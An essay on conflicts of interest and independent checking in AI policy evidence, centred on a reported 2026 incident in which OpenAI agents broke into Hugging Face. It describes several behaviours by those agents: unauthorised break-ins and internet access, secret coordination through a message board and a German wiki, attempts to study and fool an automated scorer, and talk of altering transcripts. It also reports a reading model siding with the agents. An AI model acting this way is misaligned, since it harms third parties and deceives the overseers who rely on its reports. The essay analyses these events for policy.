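People who want governments to wait for better evidence on AI can have undisclosed interests too. In 2024, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of risks should meet a high standard before governments make major policy commitments. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the seventeen had company ties the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had helped found companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. Future AI rules could affect all of these companies.

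A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" but didn't name the companies. The omission mattered because policymakers might have read a call for more evidence differently if they had known that some of the people making it worked for AI companies.

Casper and colleagues wanted governments to make AI companies register and document their systems immediately, partly to produce the missing evidence. Their paper thanks nine people for discussions and names no funder. Perhaps nobody outside their universities paid for it, but readers can't tell whether that is true or the paper left out a funder. A sentence saying there was no outside funding would have made this clear.

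A defender could point out that a quick search would have found most of the five authors' jobs. But critics could say the same about think tanks whose grants appear in the donor's database. Anyone who thinks the Meta executive should have named her employer in the article should also expect a think tank to name its main donor in its reports.

Arvind Narayanan, the AI sceptic whom Open Philanthropy named as a grantee, was one of the seventeen people who wrote a paper asking governments to demand more evidence before regulating. Open Philanthropy has therefore funded him as well as groups that want governments to act sooner.

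### What people do with a warning

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. But telling people about a conflict doesn't guarantee that they will respond sensibly.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally didn't discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict. In such experiments, one person estimates something, such as the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who earns more if the estimate is too high. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Some advisers seemed to feel entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and some exaggerated further because they expected the estimator to discount their advice.

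Suppose someone has to guess how much money is in a jar that holds $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict of interest suggests $24, and the guesser believes it, so the guess is $4 too high. If the adviser has to disclose the conflict, the suggestion might rise to $28. The guesser, now more sceptical, subtracts $3 and guesses $25, so the error grows from $4 to $5.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes later experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because guessers got feedback, could punish bad advisers, or were dealing with advisers who felt a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker doubt that these findings apply widely, because participants could often tell that an adviser had lied. In real life, biased experts usually believe their own advice, and bad results may have other causes.

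In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse, and thought it might be unnecessary if advisers had to compete for clients.

Cain and Banker declared no conflicts of interest, although Cain was defending the findings of a 2005 study he co-wrote. This is normal, because conflict statements mostly concern money. A researcher whose reputation depends on AI being dangerous, or on the danger being exaggerated, has a similar stake and usually wouldn't disclose it either.

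The coin-jar results are an imperfect guide to AI policy. RAND researchers aren't paid more when an aide overestimates a risk, and there seems to be no experiment on whether researchers make stronger claims after naming Coefficient Giving as a funder. The finding that people adjust too little for a disclosed conflict of interest is more likely to apply. Cain and Banker cite research in which people were influenced by numbers they knew were random.

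The effect of disclosure could also depend on the setting. Cain and two colleagues found that people felt pressure to follow advice after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could ignore the advice privately. An aide can more easily ignore a report in private than turn down an advocate's advice in a meeting.

### How large the discount should be

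Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, showed economists and members of the American public short descriptions of research findings and asked how much they believed each one. They then gave participants randomly varied information about the authors' interests and asked again. Learning about a conflict of interest reduced trust by 28% on average.

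| What people learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author had a financial conflict | −27% on average |
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received $1 million | −44% |
| The author's political views matched the result | −17% on average |
| A company supplied the data and could review the paper | −52% |
| A company supplied the data but waived its right to review | +12% |

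Making the payment 100 times as large reduced trust by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues think this fits better with a theory that researchers unconsciously favour their sponsors than with one that they sell their results. The sponsor's control over the work mattered much more than the size of the payment. Coefficient Giving's general support grants should therefore cause less suspicion than a contract that lets the funder review findings, but readers need to know the terms of the funding as well as the donor's name.

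Only 2% of the economists in the survey thought that members of their profession disclosed conflicts properly. If readers assume that many researchers hide their funding, they may distrust honest ones who have nothing to declare.

These figures describe how much people discount conflicted research, not necessarily how much they should. Barrios and colleagues compared them with evidence from medicine, where industry-sponsored studies were about 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. In observational studies, which track what happens without assigning treatments, the odds of such results were 22.4 times as high with industry funding. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials.

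An aide who discounted every sponsored study equally would trust the trials too little and the observational work too much. In AI and biology, the same reasoning supports discounting the randomised Active Site trial less than Brent and McKelvey's judgement that chatbots had increased the risk. But the medical figures can't show how large either discount should be, because they concern industry sponsors.

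A shared donor adds a problem that the survey didn't test, because its participants judged one finding at a time. Barrios and colleagues estimated that a paper with a conflict is worth 39% less than an identical paper without one. This is more than the 28% fall in trust because readers already suspect that some papers have hidden conflicts before anyone tells them. Suppose the aide applies that discount to five papers on chatbots and biological weapons:

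5 × (1 − 0.39) ≈ 3.

The aide would give the five papers the weight of three papers without conflicts. That is still too much weight if four of them merely cite the fifth. The aide couldn't learn this from accurate funding notes and would have to check the papers' references.

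## Does independent replication break the loop?

An aide who learns that five papers rest on one experiment needs someone to check the experiment. The donor's defenders say that anyone may do this, and that a wrong finding won't last long once outsiders look at it. How much the check helps depends on who does it. If the second team has the same donor, works from the same files and expects the same answer, it can easily repeat the first team's mistake.

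### Five kinds of independence

Fully independent checkers would pass on five counts:

1. Money: whoever paid for the finding, and any company it concerns, doesn't pay the checkers.
2. Staff: the checkers haven't worked for the people they check and don't expect to.
3. Data and model access: nobody who might dislike the result can refuse them the logs, models or volunteers they need.
4. Method: they use their own test, or their own way of reading the data, so a flaw in the original design doesn't carry over.
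5. Stake: they lose neither money nor reputation if the answer goes one way rather than the other.

Hardly anyone passes on all five, because gaining one kind of independence often means losing another. OpenAI holds the only full records of what its models do in its own tests, so a checker with good data has usually accepted OpenAI's terms. One who refuses them has to work from whatever traces reach the public internet. Skilled staff are also hard to get, since METR competes with the companies for them, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *Quick takes*. And people with no opinion about AI risk rarely volunteer to spend weeks reading logs of misbehaving models.

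Which failures of independence matter most depends on the error an aide suspects. A team that shares a donor with the original researchers can still catch a miscalculation, but it is less likely to notice an assumption that everyone the donor funds takes for granted.

Four of the findings in the table appear in letters that members of Congress sent to OpenAI in August and September 2026. The exception is METR's "time horizon", which many forecasts of AI progress rely on. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

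| Finding | Who paid | Who rechecked it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face, from its own logs; METR and Redwood Research, from OpenAI's | The accounts agree on the event and its dates |
| The agents wanted the answers to a test | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | They already had the answers and mainly wanted to fool the scorer |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | No AI company; the finders included the head of a safety nonprofit | OpenAI and volunteers | OpenAI acknowledged it; volunteers reported more sites, many unconfirmed |
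| GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in British cyber tests | The British government | Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, had a similar case | Models reached the internet in a separate test |
| METR's time horizons | METR's donors, with free model access from AI companies | METR itself | A correction cut recent models' figures by up to 20% |

METR's recheck of its time horizons fails on money, staff and stake, since METR was checking METR. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists research notes on how the results change with the modelling assumptions, and the correction came out of that work in March. It lowered METR's own headline numbers, which is reassuring. It also made little difference to the trend. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut sets a model back by

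4 × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.3 months.

The correction concerned the statistics. Refitting the curve cannot show whether METR's tasks resemble real work. To test that, an outside team would need its own tasks, the same models, and skilled people whose work on the tasks it could time.

### Three accounts of one attack

The Hugging Face attack is the best test of outside checking so far, because three parties with different interests described the same few days. Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous AI system had got in through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 events recorded on its own servers, and didn't yet know whose AI was responsible.

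Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It eventually dated the main intrusion to Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July and described a template-injection flaw that Hugging Face had already named. The two companies saw the attack from opposite sides, and Hugging Face had reported the intruder to the police before OpenAI came forward. It is hard to see how both could be wrong about the basic facts.

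Hugging Face's method was also independent, partly by accident. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack code, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to keep an open model ready. That advice suits its business of hosting open models, which is a reason to be careful with the advice but not with the logs.

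The third account came from METR and Redwood, whom OpenAI had asked to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

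The investigators also changed the explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers had understood from OpenAI's first statements that the agents broke in to find the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong flaw. So they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to trick it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they gained nothing.

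OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, describes both motives. OpenAI called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" and added that worry about the grader kept agents going for days after they had the flag. The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis, but the outside team corrected the version that had reached Congress.

Wijk and colleagues also filled a gap in OpenAI's 37-page report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't print the prompt either, but they reported that it included an instruction to use only the intended flaw and a threat to fail any other approach.

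#### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to the questions. Six of the seven resembled questions METR had proposed earlier, and OpenAI added the other, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were.

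The data improved as the work went on. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simpler search for agents that used the message board. On their last visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent that had been giving the others work.

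To check whether the new set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the set for the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had withheld the agents behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. This was a good test, but OpenAI also supplied the list of messages, so the test could not have revealed messages missing from that list.

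The method was weaker. The three investigators had only six days, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although the same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by using an open-weight model. A second reading by a rival company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to leave the company.

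OpenAI paid no fee but supplied about $400,000 of free computing. It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the outline of the terms, and it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. In a footnote, they wrote that METR relies on good relations with AI companies and that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again "impacted judgment calls" while they drafted and edited, though they stood by their conclusions. The admission deserves some weight because it was awkward for them to make.

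Others made the point more bluntly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. When the board investigates American plane crashes, it uses the manufacturers' engineers for their knowledge of the aircraft, but it chooses the questions and writes the conclusions. METR had also asked for more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thought a full inquiry, including which training runs had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

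On the other side, Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much or to let anyone in.

### What outsiders found without the company

In early September, a group of researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki for programmers and used it as a message board. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher. They told Reuters that they had searched the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour and found more than 15,000 edits by agents.

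Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that incident. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it also shows that a company can publish a frank report and still leave out a lot by choosing the report's subject.

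These researchers had a stake. One co-author, Thomas Larsen, also co-wrote the disaster scenario *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. But they needed nobody's permission, and anyone who distrusts them can check the wiki's edit history, so their beliefs matter much less than they would if the evidence were private.

Public traces rarely show who ran the agents. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed much of the activity. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told Reuters that he had counted 18 undisclosed sites. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German one. Without that acknowledgement, readers would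 have had to consider a hoax there too, since anyone can post on a wiki and claim to be an AI agent.

### Admissions against interest

Courts give extra weight to statements that damage the speaker, because people seldom invent things that hurt them. Lawyers call such a statement an admission or a statement against interest. It can substitute for a missing outside check, since the speaker's bias would discourage them from making it.

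OpenAI's incident report disclosed several facts that outsiders had no way to discover and that exposed the company to criticism. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research systems. Staff traced it to agents that were using a software store as a message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another team had seen similar behaviour in late May. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Criticism followed, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

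Lawmakers relied heavily on such material. On 10 August, 29 House members wrote to OpenAI, and 22 wrote to Anthropic about its own agents' break-ins, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The signatories also wrote to the Speaker asking for hearings, and Casar's office said they based their case on what the two companies had announced. The OpenAI letter, which the Office of Representative Casar (2026) published, has five references. Three are to pages by OpenAI and Hugging Face, two are to news stories, and none is to a think tank or research group that Coefficient Giving supports. Valerie Foushee, who had complained in 2023 that AI safety research was self-referential, signed the OpenAI letter.

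By September, the mix of sources had changed. In a letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited METR's page on the attack, the New York Times, the researchers who found the wiki, and posts by safety researchers, including some connected to the Hugging Face investigation (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Advocates had drawn on both kinds of source from the start. The notes to Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) list news stories as well as a RAND report and a Redwood blog post, both from Coefficient Giving grantees. So the loop that critics describe existed in 2026, but the news involved had first come from the companies.

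A good objection to all this is that alarm about a company's models can also make them look powerful, as Kevin Bass argued about Anthropic. In the same post that described its failures, OpenAI called its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative". On 6 September, it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade itself. The claim to have reached the goal flatters OpenAI, so it should get none of the credit due to an admission.

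A rough calculation shows how much the objection matters. Take a claim that an aide thinks has a 20% chance of being true. If a company would publish it half the time when true, and one time in 100 when false, its publication raises the chance to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 93%.

If the claim also makes the company look impressive, it might publish a false or inflated version one time in ten. The figure is then

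(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%.

An aide should therefore consider the parts of a company's report separately. OpenAI's claim that its agents can break into other firms is partly flattering, but its admission that it saw the signs in May and June and let the run continue is not, and investors would not pay extra for it. Even the flattering claim had support, since Hugging Face had the logs from its own servers. OpenAI also says it delayed some of its largest training runs, which would be expensive to do just for publicity.

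The timing weakens the admission a little. Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police, so OpenAI was choosing between confessing early and waiting to be caught. An admission is also evidence only for what it contains, so lawmakers learned nothing about the German wiki from OpenAI's openness about Hugging Face.

### Government institutes as checkers

Government institutes look like the natural outsiders, because taxpayers fund them. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice engaged with real outside accounts and services during its cyber tests, although the task didn't require it. Irregular reported a case in which models got onto the internet after being told they had no access. In one respect, these are better checks than anything METR and Redwood could do in OpenAI's offices, because separate teams ran separate tests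 and found that OpenAI's models overstepped in both.

The institutes do less well on the other counts. They test unreleased models only if the companies hand them over. In June, the Trump administration asked developers to allow government review before release, but FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes this as a voluntary commitment. When the House members wrote about the British result, they referred readers to a page on OpenAI's website.

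The institutes also hire from a small pool. In 2024, the American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chose Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, the grantee where METR began. Jade Leung, who became the British institute's chief technology officer, had helped start GovAI and had also worked at OpenAI. Few other people had the relevant experience. But a lawmaker who worries that the same community makes the claims and checks them won't be much reassured by these moves to government.

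The institutes can also have financial ties to the groups they might check, since the British institute helps fund METR. If either confirmed one of the other's measurements, a critic could fairly ask whether it had a stake in the other's reputation.

Governments also have a stake in the findings. Representative Jay Obernolte said that the Hugging Face attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" when he argued for giving the centre more resources. An agency has a reason to report alarming results if they increase its budget, and a reason to avoid them if it answers to an administration keen on AI investment. Public funding also doesn't guarantee that an agency will publish its methods. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the Trump administration under the Freedom of Information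 Act to obtain a federal framework, probably the one for testing models.

Governments can compel a company to release its records, which METR and the volunteers can't do. The House members asked OpenAI to release its logs by 24 August, and Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September. These were requests that a company can ignore, but it can't lawfully ignore a subpoena. Congress could also give an institute the right to see a company's records after a serious incident, on terms the company doesn't set. That would solve the access problem for that institute, but it would still have to find staff.

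### Which questions, and what follows from the answers

Even a perfect repeat of a study answers the question that the first team asked. Seven hundred agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the share that took part was at most

700 / 20,000 = 3.5%.

Yet of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. Someone who wants to know how often an agent goes wrong would quote the small number, and someone who wants to know what happens once agents find one another would quote the large one. An independent team with the same logs would confirm both numbers, but replication can't correct a donor's choice of which question to fund.

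The step from finding to recommendation is even further out of reach. Politicians and advocates drew at least five remedies from the same attack:

| Who | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A law requiring "kill switches" that shut models down quickly |
| Representative Lori Trahan | Hearings and the FRONTIER Act, her oversight bill with Obernolte |
| Obernolte | More resources for CAISI |
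| Blumenthal | Compulsory independent audits, under his own bill |
| Three state lawmakers, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores | A safety pact among AI companies |

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports the state lawmakers' proposal, and FedScoop and Blumenthal's letter cover the others. None of these people disputes the facts of the attack, but they differ over how much harm to expect, what companies will do without a law, and which rules would work.

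Findings can also change slightly as others repeat them. Blumenthal wrote that the agents "displayed a concern about being caught", which would probably make a reader picture them hiding from OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues reported that, in every case they saw of agents talking about altering their transcripts, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and not people. Both descriptions involve deception, but an agent that cheats on a test calls for different precautions than one that hides from its owners.

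Sometimes the same person investigates an incident, interprets it publicly and is scheduled to brief policymakers. Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". She labelled the post as personal opinion and kept it separate from the investigation. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists her as a speaker for 16 September, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. She is an obvious choice, as one of three outsiders who had worked through the transcripts. Still, anyone she briefs gets both the finding and its interpretation from someone who was already working on AI risk before the attack, and no re-analysis of the logs could separate the two.

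Comparing proposed remedies with the facts can rule some of them in or out. OpenAI could already stop its agents. Staff considered doing so on 27 June but decided against it, and they began shutting down the runs on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. A kill switch would not have helped because staff hadn't understood what they were seeing. That favours better monitoring and some outside pressure to act on alerts, although a legislator who expects faster agents next time might reasonably want a kill switch as well.
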